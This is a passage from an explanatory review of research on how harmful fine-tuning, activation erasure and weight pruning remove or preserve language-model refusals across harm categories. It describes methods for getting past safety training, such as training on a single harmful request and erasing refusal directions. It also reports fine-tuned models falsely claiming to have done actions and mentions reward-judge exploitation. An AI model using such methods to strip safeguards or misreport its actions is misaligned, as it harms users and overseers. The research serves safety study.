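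Russinovich and colleagues published results for each category only for GPT-OSS-20B. The other models have only pooled rates, which support weaker conclusions. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to all but 11 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests. Each category has ten requests, so at most one category can have had no harmful answers. Gemma 3 12B gave harmful answers to 336 requests, so its compliance spread beyond fake news, but the remaining 104 requests could include every request in as many as ten categories.

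### Which categories moved least

The breadth is much easier to see in GPT-OSS-20B. For some of the 44 categories, the next table shows how many of the category's ten requests got harmful answers.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news (the trained category) | 2 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 | 10 |
| System intrusion | 0 | 10 |
| Malware | 0 | 9 |
| Fraud | 0 | 9 |
| Violent crimes | 0 | 9 |
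| Child-related crimes | 0 | 8 |
| Terrorism | 0 | 7 |
| Sexual crimes | 0 | 6 |
| Violations involving personal information | 0 | 6 |
| Legal advice | 5 | 10 |
| Medical advice | 7 | 10 |

The ASR rose in all 44 categories. Before the training, GPT-OSS-20B gave no harmful answers in 25 of them, which together contain 250 requests. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to 224 of those requests, or 90%.

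The ASR rose by 80 points for fake news and by an average of 80 points across the other 43 categories, which gives a spillover ratio of almost exactly 1. Because fake news ended at 100%, the ratio doesn't show whether the categories changed at the same pace.

Medical advice had the smallest rise, 30 points, but that took it to 100%. The lowest final rates were 60% for both sexual crimes and personal information, and 70% for terrorism. With only ten requests per category, the differences could be partly chance. If every category had the average rate of 93%, there would be only about a 1% chance of finding two or more at 60% or below, but a rate of 70% in one category would be unremarkable.

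Every category of insults, threats and obscenity reached 100%, as did every category of professional advice. Nineteen categories stayed below 100%, and most of them are crimes. Similarity to fake news doesn't explain this pattern well, because requests about breaking into computer systems have little to do with misinformation, yet they went from no harmful answers to ten out of ten.

The severity of the harm may better explain why refusals persisted in some categories. Developers may train models more heavily to refuse requests about sexual crimes or terrorism, which would make those refusals harder to remove. Alternatively, the model may have stopped refusing but lacked the information. SORRY-Bench counts an empty answer as a refusal, and a model asked for a private person's details may not have them. Lermen and colleagues' copyright questions had the same problem. Across the two most resistant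 categories, only eight requests in total got no harmful answer, and someone would have to read those eight answers to tell whether the model refused or lacked the information.

The test also covered only requests phrased as instructions, like the training request, because Xie and colleagues wrote all 440 basic SORRY-Bench requests that way. They also supply 20 kinds of rewording, including questions, slang and translations. Testing on these could show whether the effect spreads as widely across wordings as it does across topics.

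### The reward and the choice of request

The reward favored harmful compliance in general and wasn't specific to misinformation. Because training used only one request, it never rewarded the model for refusing other kinds of harm, so nothing in training taught it to treat fake news as an exception. The broad spread therefore shows what happens by default when training doesn't separate the categories.

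The result doesn't show that a model can't separate the harm categories. A harder test would reward the model for complying with requests for fake news and for refusing requests in every other category. If the model learned both quickly, its refusals in different categories could not depend entirely on one inseparable mechanism. If it kept complying in the other categories despite being rewarded for refusing, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the original result.

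Russinovich and colleagues did not try any other single request, so they filled in only one row of a transfer matrix, from fake news to every other category, for one model. Training on a request about malware might have spread less. In the circuit-breaker experiment by Zou and colleagues, training on misinformation carried over to other categories much better than training on cybercrime did. That experiment was safety training by a different method, but it gives a reason not to assume that all requests have the same effect.

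Three models were each trained separately on two larger sets of requests, one from AdvBench and one from StrongREJECT, and the average ASR was between 78% and 87% in all six cases. Across all 15 models, the average ASR on SORRY-Bench was 93% after training on a full set of harmful requests and 92% after training on the single request. A greater variety of harms in the training data therefore added almost nothing to the final rate, although both figures are close to the maximum.

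Kabir and Tiganj trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of six categories, using eight requests per category: criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, and violence and extremism. They then tested every version on 16 categories. Harmfulness averaged about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 and was only slightly higher in the category a model had trained on. This makes it unlikely that the result for fake news depended on an unusually influential request.

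Although privacy was the main exception, *Safety at One Shot* restored nearly all refusals by training on a single privacy refusal. If both results are typical, privacy refusals spread easily while compliance with privacy requests spreads less. But the two experiments used different models and definitions of privacy, and Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat their training runs with different random seeds.

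The researchers also asked models about things that don't exist and measured how often the models accepted the false premise and made up an answer. After reinforcement learning on a mixture of 64 harmful requests, this rate rose from 61% to 99% for Qwen and from 16% to 97% for Llama. The altered models also claimed to have carried out actions they could not perform. The training evidently affected more than refusals of harmful requests, and a general tendency to go along with any request could account for a good part of the spillover between harm categories.

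A small amount of further training taught the models to admit when they couldn't do something. Llama's rate of false acceptance fell to 2%, but it remained almost as willing to help with harmful requests as before. The cause of harmful compliance is therefore at least partly separate from the tendency to make things up, even though the same training produced both.

### Ratings of harmfulness

Russinovich and colleagues also looked for changes behind the loss of refusals. They had a Gemma model rate how harmful 100 SORRY-Bench requests were, from 0 for safe to 9 for harmful, before and after training on the single request. For each request they used the expected rating, which weights every possible rating by the probability the model gives it:

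expected rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + ... + 9 × P(9)

If a model gives a 60% probability to a rating of 8 and 40% to a rating of 5, the expected rating is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. This measure can detect a shift in the model's judgement even when its most likely rating stays the same.

The average harmfulness rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. The altered model gave lower ratings to 93% of the requests and higher ratings to 3%. The researchers think the training changed the model's general notion of harmfulness instead of weakening refusals one category at a time. If a model refuses requests it judges harmful enough, judging all requests as less harmful would weaken its refusals in every category, including those it was not trained on.

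The ratings fit this explanation but don't establish it. With 100 requests across 44 categories, each category has only two or three, too few to show that the shift was equally large in all of them. The average of almost 6 is also still in the harmful half of the scale. Both Gemma models in the study complied with at least 76% of SORRY-Bench requests after training, so the rated model must have complied with many requests it still considered fairly harmful. Either the threshold for refusing is somewhere around 7, in which case a two-point drop would be enough to prevent many refusals, or the training also weakened the link between judging a request harmful and refusing it.

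The lower ratings could be a side effect of learning to comply. The model may understate the harm in a request when rating it, just as it does when answering it. Asking the model to rate other qualities of the same requests, such as difficulty, would help show whether the training changed its judgements of harm specifically or lowered its ratings in general.

Kabir and Tiganj found much less change in such judgements after reinforcement learning. They asked their models whether harmful requests violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse them and how much practical harmful guidance they sought. The models trained with reinforcement learning now complied with these requests, but their answers were still close to those of the original models. The supervised models largely lost the ability to make these judgements.

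The studies may disagree because they used different questions and different models. A model can state what a safe assistant should do, as it can state any other rule, without itself treating the request as harmful. Scores near the top of a scale can also hide a moderate decline. But the judgments that Kabir and Tiganj measured still influenced behavior somewhat. When they told the altered models to reflect on safety before answering, Qwen's harmfulness score fell from 5.0 to 1.0, the lowest possible, and Llama's from 5.0 to 2.7. Harmful compliance can therefore spread widely in models that still recognize harm when prompted to consider it, so a weaker notion of harm can't fully explain the spread.

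### The refusal subspace before and after

The other internal test used a model's activations, or internal representations, which lie in a space with thousands of dimensions. Certain directions in that space separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Russinovich and colleagues treated the four main directions of this kind in Gemma 2 9B as a refusal subspace. They identified one subspace for the original model and one for the model trained on the single request.

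They then gave the original model 42 harmful requests and erased the part of its activations that lay in one subspace or the other. If a subspace carries the signal that leads to refusals, erasing it should make the model comply.

| Change to the original model's activations | Requests refused, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| None | 42 (100%) |
| Original subspace removed | 12 (28.6%) |
| Altered model's subspace removed | 26 (61.9%) |
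| Original subspace removed, altered model's put in its place | 20 (47.6%) |

Removing the original model's subspace stopped 30 refusals, while removing the altered model's subspace stopped only 16. After training, the directions that separated harmful from harmless requests still overlapped with those the original model used to refuse, but no longer matched them well.

The researchers measured the mismatch with principal angles, which are the angles between the most closely matched pairs of directions in two subspaces. At 0° the two directions in a pair are identical, and at 90° they are perpendicular. The average angle was 29.2°. Two unrelated four-dimensional subspaces in a space this large would usually be close to 90° apart, so the altered subspace had rotated noticeably but was still much closer to the original than an unrelated one would be.

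A simplified case shows how an angle of this size could lead to the results in the table. Suppose each subspace were a single line and the whole refusal signal lay along the original line. Erasing everything along a second line 29.2° away would leave about half of the signal (sin 29.2° = 0.49), so the model would plausibly keep more of its refusals than if the whole signal were erased. The real subspaces have four directions each, and an average angle doesn't show whether all four turned equally or one turned a lot.

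Replacing the original subspace with the altered one restored only eight of the 30 lost refusals. With 42 requests, every percentage except the 100% has a standard error of seven or eight points, so this partial recovery is much less certain than the gap between 28.6% and 61.9%.

These measurements suggest that the training rotated a general refusal signal. They don't show whether the signal also became weaker, because an angle doesn't measure strength. Kabir and Tiganj measured strength in their models and found that reinforcement learning left much more of the original refusal signal in place than supervised harmful training did. Adding the original refusal direction back restored refusals only partly after reinforcement learning, and hardly at all after supervised training. So in their models, much of the signal remained after reinforcement learning but no longer had the same effect on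 the answer.

The main weakness in the evidence on a shared mechanism is that both teams estimated refusal signals from many kinds of harmful requests together. This method finds what those requests have in common and can miss signals specific to fraud or hate speech. Removing the original subspace stopped most refusals, so it does seem to matter for a wide range of requests. But the 12 remaining refusals might have had other causes, and the experiment doesn't show that training on fake news affected the other categories by rotating this subspace. The evidence would be more convincing if restoring the original subspace in the altered model brought back refusals in each category separately.

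### An image model where the effect spread only weakly

In the same study, Russinovich and colleagues applied their method to a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text, and the result limits how far these findings generalize. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Stable Diffusion cannot refuse in words, so its safe response to a harmful request is a harmless picture.

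The researchers trained the image model on 200 requests for sexual content and tested it on new requests for sexual, violent and disturbing images. The share of sexual requests that produced harmful images rose from 56% to nearly 90%. The changes for violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent. Training on only ten sexual requests gave similar results. In its summary, Microsoft says the ten-request experiment extends the findings for language models, but doesn't mention how weakly the effect spread to other categories.

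The image model received 200 times as many training requests as the language models and still showed less spillover. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the image model's safety tuning was already failing on more than half of the sexual requests. The experiment also used the same automated judge, ImageGuard, to reward images during training and to score them afterwards. *T2ISafety*, the benchmark that introduced ImageGuard, reports that its ratings agree with people's better than an older classifier's do. Even so, a model rewarded by a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the image model exploited mistakes specific to sexual images, the rise in the trained category would be exaggerated and the spread to the others would look weaker than it was.

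The researchers suggest that harmful fine-tuning often works like a switch in language models, which learned about all kinds of harm during pretraining and can use that knowledge once they stop refusing. An image model may have learned some harmful subjects much less thoroughly, and safety tuning may have suppressed the concepts themselves as well as teaching the model not to depict them. If so, training it on sexual images wouldn't be enough to make it produce violent ones, because it would first have to learn or relearn what to draw.

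This would explain the difference and still be consistent with a shared safety mechanism in language models. A model could lose its safeguards in every category and still lack the ability to produce some kinds of harmful content. But the difference could also come from how the image model became safe in the first place.

In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the safety tuning behind this version of Stable Diffusion. They trained separately on each category of harm, such as hate, sexual content or violence, rather than on all harms together. Each category had its own set of small parameter changes, called a safety expert. They then merged the experts into one. For each neuron, they kept the parameters of the expert that most often had the strongest response across a sample of unsafe requests.

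The developers chose this method because they assumed that different parts of the model produce different harms, so that different weights produce the blood in a violent image and naked skin. If they were right, the safety tuning for sexual content and the safety tuning for violence mostly changed different neurons. Harmful fine-tuning on sexual requests could then undo the safety tuning for sexual content and leave much of the tuning for violence intact. The weak spread would reflect how the developers divided the safety training.

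Liu and colleagues had the image model itself generate the harmful examples for safety tuning in every category, so it could already produce at least some violent images. This is evidence against the idea that violent concepts were missing from the start. The safety tuning might have suppressed these concepts so deeply that the model had to relearn them, in which case Russinovich and colleagues' explanation would be partly right. But uneven knowledge from pretraining seems less likely to be the main cause.

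To help separate these explanations, researchers could safety-tune the same image model on all the categories together, then train it on sexual requests again. If compliance then spread to violent images, the separate experts probably caused the weak spillover. If it still stayed mostly within sexual content, the cause would more likely be how image models represent what they draw. The comparison might be difficult, since Liu and colleagues divided the training partly because their results got worse as they added more concepts to a single run.

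The same question applies to language models. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, trained models to refuse many kinds of harm together, usually in similar words. If such training ties the categories to a common response, fine-tuning on a single harmful request may undo those refusals together. This could happen because of how the model learned to refuse, even if nothing about harm itself requires the categories to share a mechanism.

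## Removing the weights behind harmful answers in one category

Fine-tuning can change any of a model's billions of parameters, so its results don't directly show whether different harm categories depend on the same ones. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (later retitled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*), Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed parameters instead of training them. They used harmful answers in one category to choose which parameters to remove, then tested the model on another category. The removal made the models worse at producing harmful answers in the other categories too. This is evidence about how models write harmful answers, but only indirectly about how they refuse to.

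### How the researchers chose the weights

Pruning means setting selected weights to zero. A weight is a parameter that multiplies a number passing through the network, so a weight of zero contributes nothing. Engineers usually prune models to make them smaller. Orgad and colleagues compare their use of pruning to studies of brain injuries, in which researchers learn what a part of the brain does from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged.

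To find the weights behind harmful answers, they gave each weight a score:

score = weight × gradient of the loss on a harmful answer

Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of the score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers averaged the scores over many answers and looked for the weights with the most negative averages. The scores are only estimates, because they are calculated for one weight at a time, as if the loss changed linearly with that weight.

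Many of the weights that support harmful answers also support ordinary writing. The researchers therefore scored every weight again on answers to harmless Alpaca instructions and spared the ones that mattered most there:

pruned weights = top weights for harmful answers, minus top weights for ordinary answers

The experiment used 412 harmful requests from AdvBench and 412 harmless instructions. The harmful answers came from a version of each model with its refusals disabled. The researchers removed about 0.0005% of all parameters, which would be about 40,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

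Pruning tests whether harm categories share weights more directly than fine-tuning does, because it removes weights without teaching the model anything new. Training on fraud could affect answers about hate speech in many ways, such as by teaching the model to comply in general or by changing weights it had never used for fraud. If removing weights chosen for their role in fraud answers also disrupts answers about hate speech, the model must have used some of those weights for both, unless the pruning damaged the model in general.

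### The effect on harmful answers and its cost

Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on 150 HEx-PHI requests about adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives low scores to answers that comply but give no specific information. The unpruned models refuse most plain requests, so the main tests used attacks that get past refusals.

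Pruning lowered harmfulness in nearly every comparison, but by very different amounts. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, which can weaken refusals, the unpruned Llama model scored 0.30 and the pruned one 0.04. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were closer, at 0.22 unpruned and 0.15 pruned.

In the hardest test, the researchers removed the model's refusals and also used an attack. Pruning lowered Llama's score on HEx-PHI from 0.67 to 0.35, so about half of the harmfulness remained. In the same kind of test with AdvBench requests that were not used to select the weights, pruning lowered Llama's score by up to 97%. The two tests may have involved different amounts of pruning, but the gap suggests that the selected weights mattered most for requests similar to those used to select them.

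Removing the weights reduced the models' ordinary abilities only slightly. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 64%, and the smaller Qwen model's fell from 69% to 65%. Average accuracy on a group of other standard tests fell by five points for Llama and four for Qwen.

Pruning harmed the models' answers much more when a harmless request was close to a harmful topic. The researchers wrote harmless questions about finance, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate on the harmless questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Both Qwen models still fully answered about nine in ten, but after pruning the smaller one apologized in 73% of cases and the larger one in 46%. The pruned weights therefore seem to support more than harmful content, because Llama also needed them to answer harmless questions on a topic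 where it had learned to refuse some requests.

Several controls suggest that general damage doesn't explain the drop in harmfulness. When Orgad and colleagues removed equally many random weights of similar size, neither harmfulness nor ordinary ability changed noticeably. Removing the next-best weights on the list instead of the best lowered harmfulness less, especially under strong attacks. When they tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, the model lost its ability to give harmful answers at about the same rate as it lost the knowledge. The method therefore can't isolate every ability, which makes its success with harmful answers more informative.

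### From one category to another

To test across categories, the researchers chose weights from one category and tested the model on another, leaving out examples that belonged to both. For malware and privacy, they left out requests to write malware that steals personal data.

They required at least 50 remaining examples, about an eighth of the full set of 412, so the scores were probably noisier than in the main experiment. Such noise would usually make the choice of weights worse and the transfer weaker, so the minimum mainly protects against missing a real effect. The rule also excludes pairs of categories that overlap too much, where transfer would be least surprising.

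Orgad and colleagues present the results as a transfer matrix for each of the three models. Five categories give 20 pairs per model, counting each direction separately. Pruning weights chosen from harmful answers in any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. For example, pruning weights chosen from malware answers also reduced harmful answers involving hate speech, physical harm and adult content.

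The result is strong evidence that harmful answers in different categories depend partly on the same weights, because otherwise pruning on malware should have left harmful answers about hate speech almost unchanged. Each category could still have other weights of its own.

The researchers also used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between sets of weights chosen from different categories. The index is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 100 weights have 50 in common, the index is 50 ÷ 150 = 0.33. Sets from two harm categories consistently overlapped more with each other than a set from a harm category did with one chosen from TriviaQA answers.

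The transfer from malware to other categories is surprising because training on cybercrime carried over poorly in the circuit-breaker experiment on a Llama model, and both methods act on the model's ability to produce harmful answers. The pruning result suggests that malware answers depend on weights that other harmful answers also use, but that training on cybercrime didn't have to change those weights. This fits the idea that the circuit-breaker training relied on technical vocabulary instead.

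The harmful answers may also share features unrelated to harm. Many AdvBench requests ask for instructions or a piece of writing, so answers about malware and physical harm may both be numbered guides. Sparing the weights that matter for Alpaca answers should protect most general writing skills. However, TriviaQA answers are short facts, which makes them a weak comparison for the overlap. Harmless guides with the same length and layout as the harmful ones would be a better control.

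Pruning also made the models refuse more. In one test with an attack, Llama refused 35% of AdvBench requests before pruning and 59% afterwards. If pruning on a single category had the same effect, some of the drop in harmful answers in other categories came from extra refusals rather than a lost ability to write those answers. The results with refusals removed show that extra refusals can't explain the whole effect of pruning on the full set, but measuring how much they contribute to the transfer between categories would require a separate transfer matrix with refusals removed.

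Orgad and colleagues have released their code and data, so the experiment should be fairly easy to check. No other team seems to have repeated the cross-category test or published a reply to it.

### Producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm

A model that can't write harmful answers may still know what harm is. To test this, the researchers measured four abilities separately. They asked the model to carry out harmful requests, counted how often it refused, asked it to explain why the requests were harmful, and asked it whether a request was harmful. The table shows the results for two models before and after the researchers removed the weights behind harmful answers.

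| Ability | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Producing harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 to 0.04 | 0.17 to 0.00 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 85% to 99% | 100% to 100% |
| Explaining the harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 to 4.2 | 5.0 to 3.9 |
| Detecting harm (accuracy) | 98.5% to 84% | 99.5% to 89% |

Pruning greatly reduced only the production of harmful answers. It left refusal intact and largely preserved explanation and detection. The researchers call the loss in those two abilities minimal, which somewhat understates it. Most of Llama's loss in detection came from harmless requests. It called 32% of them harmful after pruning, up from 2% before. Detection accuracy weights harmful and harmless requests equally, so these errors alone lowered it by 15 points.

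Unless the researchers intervened, the pruned models also refused almost every request to explain harm, and Qwen refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions about it. The researchers had to get past these refusals to measure the models' underlying abilities. They describe refusal as a gate in front of the model's other abilities, and say that pruning made the models refuse too often.

They then removed the weights behind refusal. Llama's refusal rate fell from 85% to about 10% and Qwen's from 100% to below 20%, while both models could still produce harmful answers. Either ability, producing harmful answers or refusing, can therefore be removed without removing the other. The sets of weights for the different abilities barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair, but removing one ability could still harm another. After one version of the refusal pruning, Qwen wrote fluent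 but wrong explanations, for instance that a request was harmful because its wording was unclear.

Detection was separable from refusal in Qwen. After the researchers removed the weights behind detection, the model no longer called any harmful request harmful, but it still refused 81% of them. Studies of model activations also distinguish recognizing harm from refusing it. In Llama, however, the researchers could not remove detection without ruining the model's knowledge and its ability to write coherently, so the four abilities don't separate equally well in every model.

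Pruning also left much of the knowledge behind harmful answers in place. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples partly restored their ability to give such answers. Another language model then rated how useful the answers would be to someone with harmful aims. Unpruned models given the same training had a median rating of 9 out of 10, while the pruned models got many more low ratings. The pruned models' answers often had the right format but lacked usable details.

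### Shared production and shared refusal

Harm categories could share a mechanism for producing harmful answers without sharing one for refusing harmful requests. For example, a model might use one set of weights to write all harmful answers but have a separate refusal mechanism for each category. Pruning the weights identified using fraud answers would then spoil harmful answers in every category. But harmful fine-tuning on fraud might disable only the refusals for fraud, so the model would still refuse requests for hate speech.

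A model could also have the opposite arrangement, with one refusal mechanism for all harms and a separate mechanism for writing each kind of harmful answer. Fine-tuning on fraud could then remove refusals in every category, while pruning the weights behind harmful answers about fraud would affect only those answers.

The cross-category pruning results rule out the possibility that the model uses completely separate weights to produce harmful answers in each category, but refusal could still be either shared across categories or separate. Testing refusal the same way would require choosing weights using refusals in one category, pruning them, and measuring refusals in another. Orgad and colleagues didn't separate the categories in their refusal experiments.

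The researchers found that refusal depends on a much smaller part of the network than harmful answers do. Removing refusal weights from a run of neighboring layers, between 11% and 16% of the model, had the same effect as removing them from every layer. The weights behind harmful answers were few but spread out. In Llama, the researchers had to prune them from half of the layers to match the full effect, and in the Qwen models no run covering half of the layers was enough.

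Refusals in all five categories seem to depend on the same few layers, which makes a shared refusal mechanism more plausible. But those layers could instead contain a separate mechanism for each category.

Safety fine-tuning could spread across harm categories because the model refuses more or because it becomes worse at writing harmful answers. Harmful fine-tuning of an aligned model mostly has to remove refusals, since the model can usually already write harmful answers. The two kinds of training could therefore produce mirror-image transfer matrices through different mechanisms.

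### What safety training changes

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training concentrates the ability to give harmful answers in fewer weights, an effect they call compression. Pruning could usually remove much more of the harmfulness from models with safety training than from models without it, for the same loss of ordinary ability. When the models were attacked, pruning that lowered TriviaQA scores by at most five points reduced harmfulness by 92% in the aligned Llama model but by only 48% in the pretrained model it came from.

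The clearest evidence comes from OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The table uses the same limit of five points.

| Training stage | Reduction in harmfulness under an attack | Reduction after refusals were also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37% | not tested |
| Further pretraining | 46% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70% | not tested |
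| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seemed to work well, but mostly because it made the model refuse more. Once the researchers removed refusals, pruning reduced harmful answers by only 39%. After preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, pruning worked well even without refusals.

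The researchers infer that a model first learns to refuse, and that longer safety training then separates the ability to produce harmful answers from other abilities. They say a more controlled experiment would be needed to tell whether preference training itself causes this separation, because each version of OLMo had also received more training than the one before.

Other models fit this explanation less well. Pruning worked almost as well on the pretrained Qwen models as on the aligned ones. The pretrained models already refused many requests, so the researchers suggest that Qwen's pretraining data included examples of refusals. The researchers could not separate harmful answers from ordinary ability in the smallest Qwen model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The separation was clearest in the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

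Compression is separate from sharing between categories. The cross-category tests covered only aligned models, so they don't show whether malware and hate speech already depended on the same weights before safety training. Running the same tests on each version of OLMo would help answer this. If transfer between categories appeared only after safety training, that training would have created much of the shared structure, whereas transfer in the base model would mean the structure came from pretraining.

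Orgad and colleagues also say that compression explains emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. If a few weights support many kinds of harmful behavior, training that changes them for one kind will affect the others. They make this claim in the abstract of the version listed by ICML, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, and in the version listed by ICLR, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*.

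Further experiments by Orgad and colleagues support only part of this explanation. When they used the bad advice to choose which weights to prune before fine-tuning, the models still learned to give bad advice but behaved badly in other conversations much less often. Pruning weights chosen using one kind of bad advice usually worked for another kind as well. But pruning the weights behind answers to harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. They conclude that complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment seem to be distinct phenomena.

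This explanation has not been tested as directly for harmful fine-tuning. Researchers could freeze the weights behind harmful answers while training a model to comply with requests for fraud. If the model still began to comply with requests for hate speech, that would show that compliance can spread without changes to those weights, and a shared refusal mechanism would be a more likely cause.

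## Refusal directions and category-specific harm signals

Orgad and colleagues showed by pruning that harmful answers in different categories depend partly on the same weights, but they left open whether refusals do too. Other studies, which examined models' activations, suggest that refusals look much the same whatever the harm, while the signals that mark a request as harmful differ more between categories.

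### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) laid the basis for much of this work in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present in a model's activations more or less strongly. Researchers find the one for refusal by subtracting one average from another:

refusal direction = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

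Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a refusal direction of (4, 0). Its second number is zero because the two averages match there. Researchers call this method difference-in-means and usually apply it to activations at the last token of the input, just before the model starts its answer.

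The refusal direction causally affects whether a model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes findings that a model with the direction erased complies with harmful requests and stays just as useful for other tasks. Adding the direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests.

If all refusals depend on one direction, any fine-tuning that weakens it should weaken refusals in every category. But difference-in-means could easily miss a signal specific to one category, because it averages across all of them. With 11 equally large categories, averaging reduces such a signal to one eleventh of its strength.

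A single direction also predicts refusals well in newer models. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used a weighted sum of the activations at the last token to predict refusals in seven models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. When the prediction was uncertain, they used a slower check of the answer's opening words. The combination sorted requests about as accurately as the slower check alone. This is weaker evidence than erasing the direction, because a score can predict refusals without measuring their cause.

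### Recognizing harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues asked whether the refusal direction also represents harm. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the whole input, after the markers that a chat system adds to tell the model to answer.

At each point they scored requests by their similarity to two groups that the model had handled correctly:

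score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to accepted harmless requests

At the end of the request, the model's activations for harmful requests it wrongly accepted mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and its activations for harmless requests it wrongly refused resembled those for other harmless ones. At the end of the whole input, the activations instead reflected whether the model was about to accept or refuse. A model therefore seems to register harm first and settle on a refusal slightly later.

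Zhao and colleagues then used difference-in-means at the end of the request to find a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2 it was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. To test whether the two directions also had different effects, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the answers towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No", although it makes a model refuse when given the request on its own.

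The harmfulness and refusal signals are normally linked. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction triggered far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, so the link from recognizing harm to refusing is stronger in some models than in others.

Models also don't always recognize the harm in requests they accept. When the researchers used the harm signal to classify harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the models had accepted, it marked 94% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. SORRY-Bench has many borderline categories, and the newer models may not have recognized some of these requests as harmful. If so, safety fine-tuning would have to teach them to recognize the harm as well as to refuse the requests.

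### What harmful fine-tuning did to each signal

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then complied with harmful requests that were not in the training data, but their harm signal for those requests stayed almost unchanged, even after training on all 400 requests.

The refusal direction also remained after fine-tuning. At the end of the input, the models' activations still differed between harmless requests and the harmful ones they now accepted. Adding this difference to the activations for new harmless requests made the models refuse them at high rates, though the effect weakened slightly with more training data. The researchers did not report how strongly harmful requests still activated the direction. Training may have left the direction usable but made harmful requests activate it less, which would help explain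 why a single refusal example can restore so much refusal.

Kabir and Tiganj's supervised models and Russinovich and colleagues' altered Gemma model changed more in how they judged harm. Both teams asked the models for judgements, whereas Zhao and colleagues read the harm signal from the activations. A fine-tuned model could keep the signal but no longer use it when asked about harm. The studies also used different models and training data, so only applying both methods to the same fine-tuned model could show whether the method explains the different results.

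Zhao and colleagues drew their harmful examples from general datasets, so the result doesn't show what training on fraud alone would do. They suggest that narrow fine-tuning may have broad effects because it often acts on refusal signals that different topics share, while harm signals are more specific to a category. They did not test this explanation.

### How far harm signals differ between categories

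The evidence for this explanation comes from the CatQA benchmark, which Zhao and colleagues used to find a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate speech had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those of the other categories, an angle of about 53°. For the refusal directions, the average was 0.89, or about 27°.

The refusal directions may be similar simply because models refuse most things in the same words. The harmfulness directions may differ partly because each category covers different topics. If researchers find a direction by comparing hateful requests with ordinary harmless ones, it reflects the topic of ethnic groups as well as the harm.

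The researchers got better evidence from an intervention. They took harmful requests about hate, subtracted one category's harmfulness direction at a time, and asked Qwen2 whether the requests could cause harm. When they subtracted the hate direction, the model always answered "No". Subtracting the adult content direction worked equally well, but the political campaigning direction produced only 32% "No" answers, and the average of all the categories produced 52%. Qwen2 therefore doesn't rely on a single harm signal that is equally strong in every category. Hate speech and adult content also seem to share something that political campaigning lacks.

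The same problem appeared when Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal as a detector. They built the detector from a general set of harmful requests and tested it on harmful texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset. They then added a few examples from the category they were testing. The table shows the share of harmful texts it detected before and after this addition.

| Category of text | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
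|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 82% to 95% | 27% to 93% | 22% to 94% |
| Hate | 82% to 83% | 42% to 91% | 40% to 92% |
| Self-harm | 94% to 96% | 53% to 92% | 51% to 92% |
| Violence | 80% to 83% | 40% to 86% | 37% to 88% |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the general harm signal missed about half or more of the texts in each of these categories, but a few dozen examples were enough to find most of them. Some of the improvement may come from the form of the examples, because the original examples were instructions and many of the texts in this dataset aren't.

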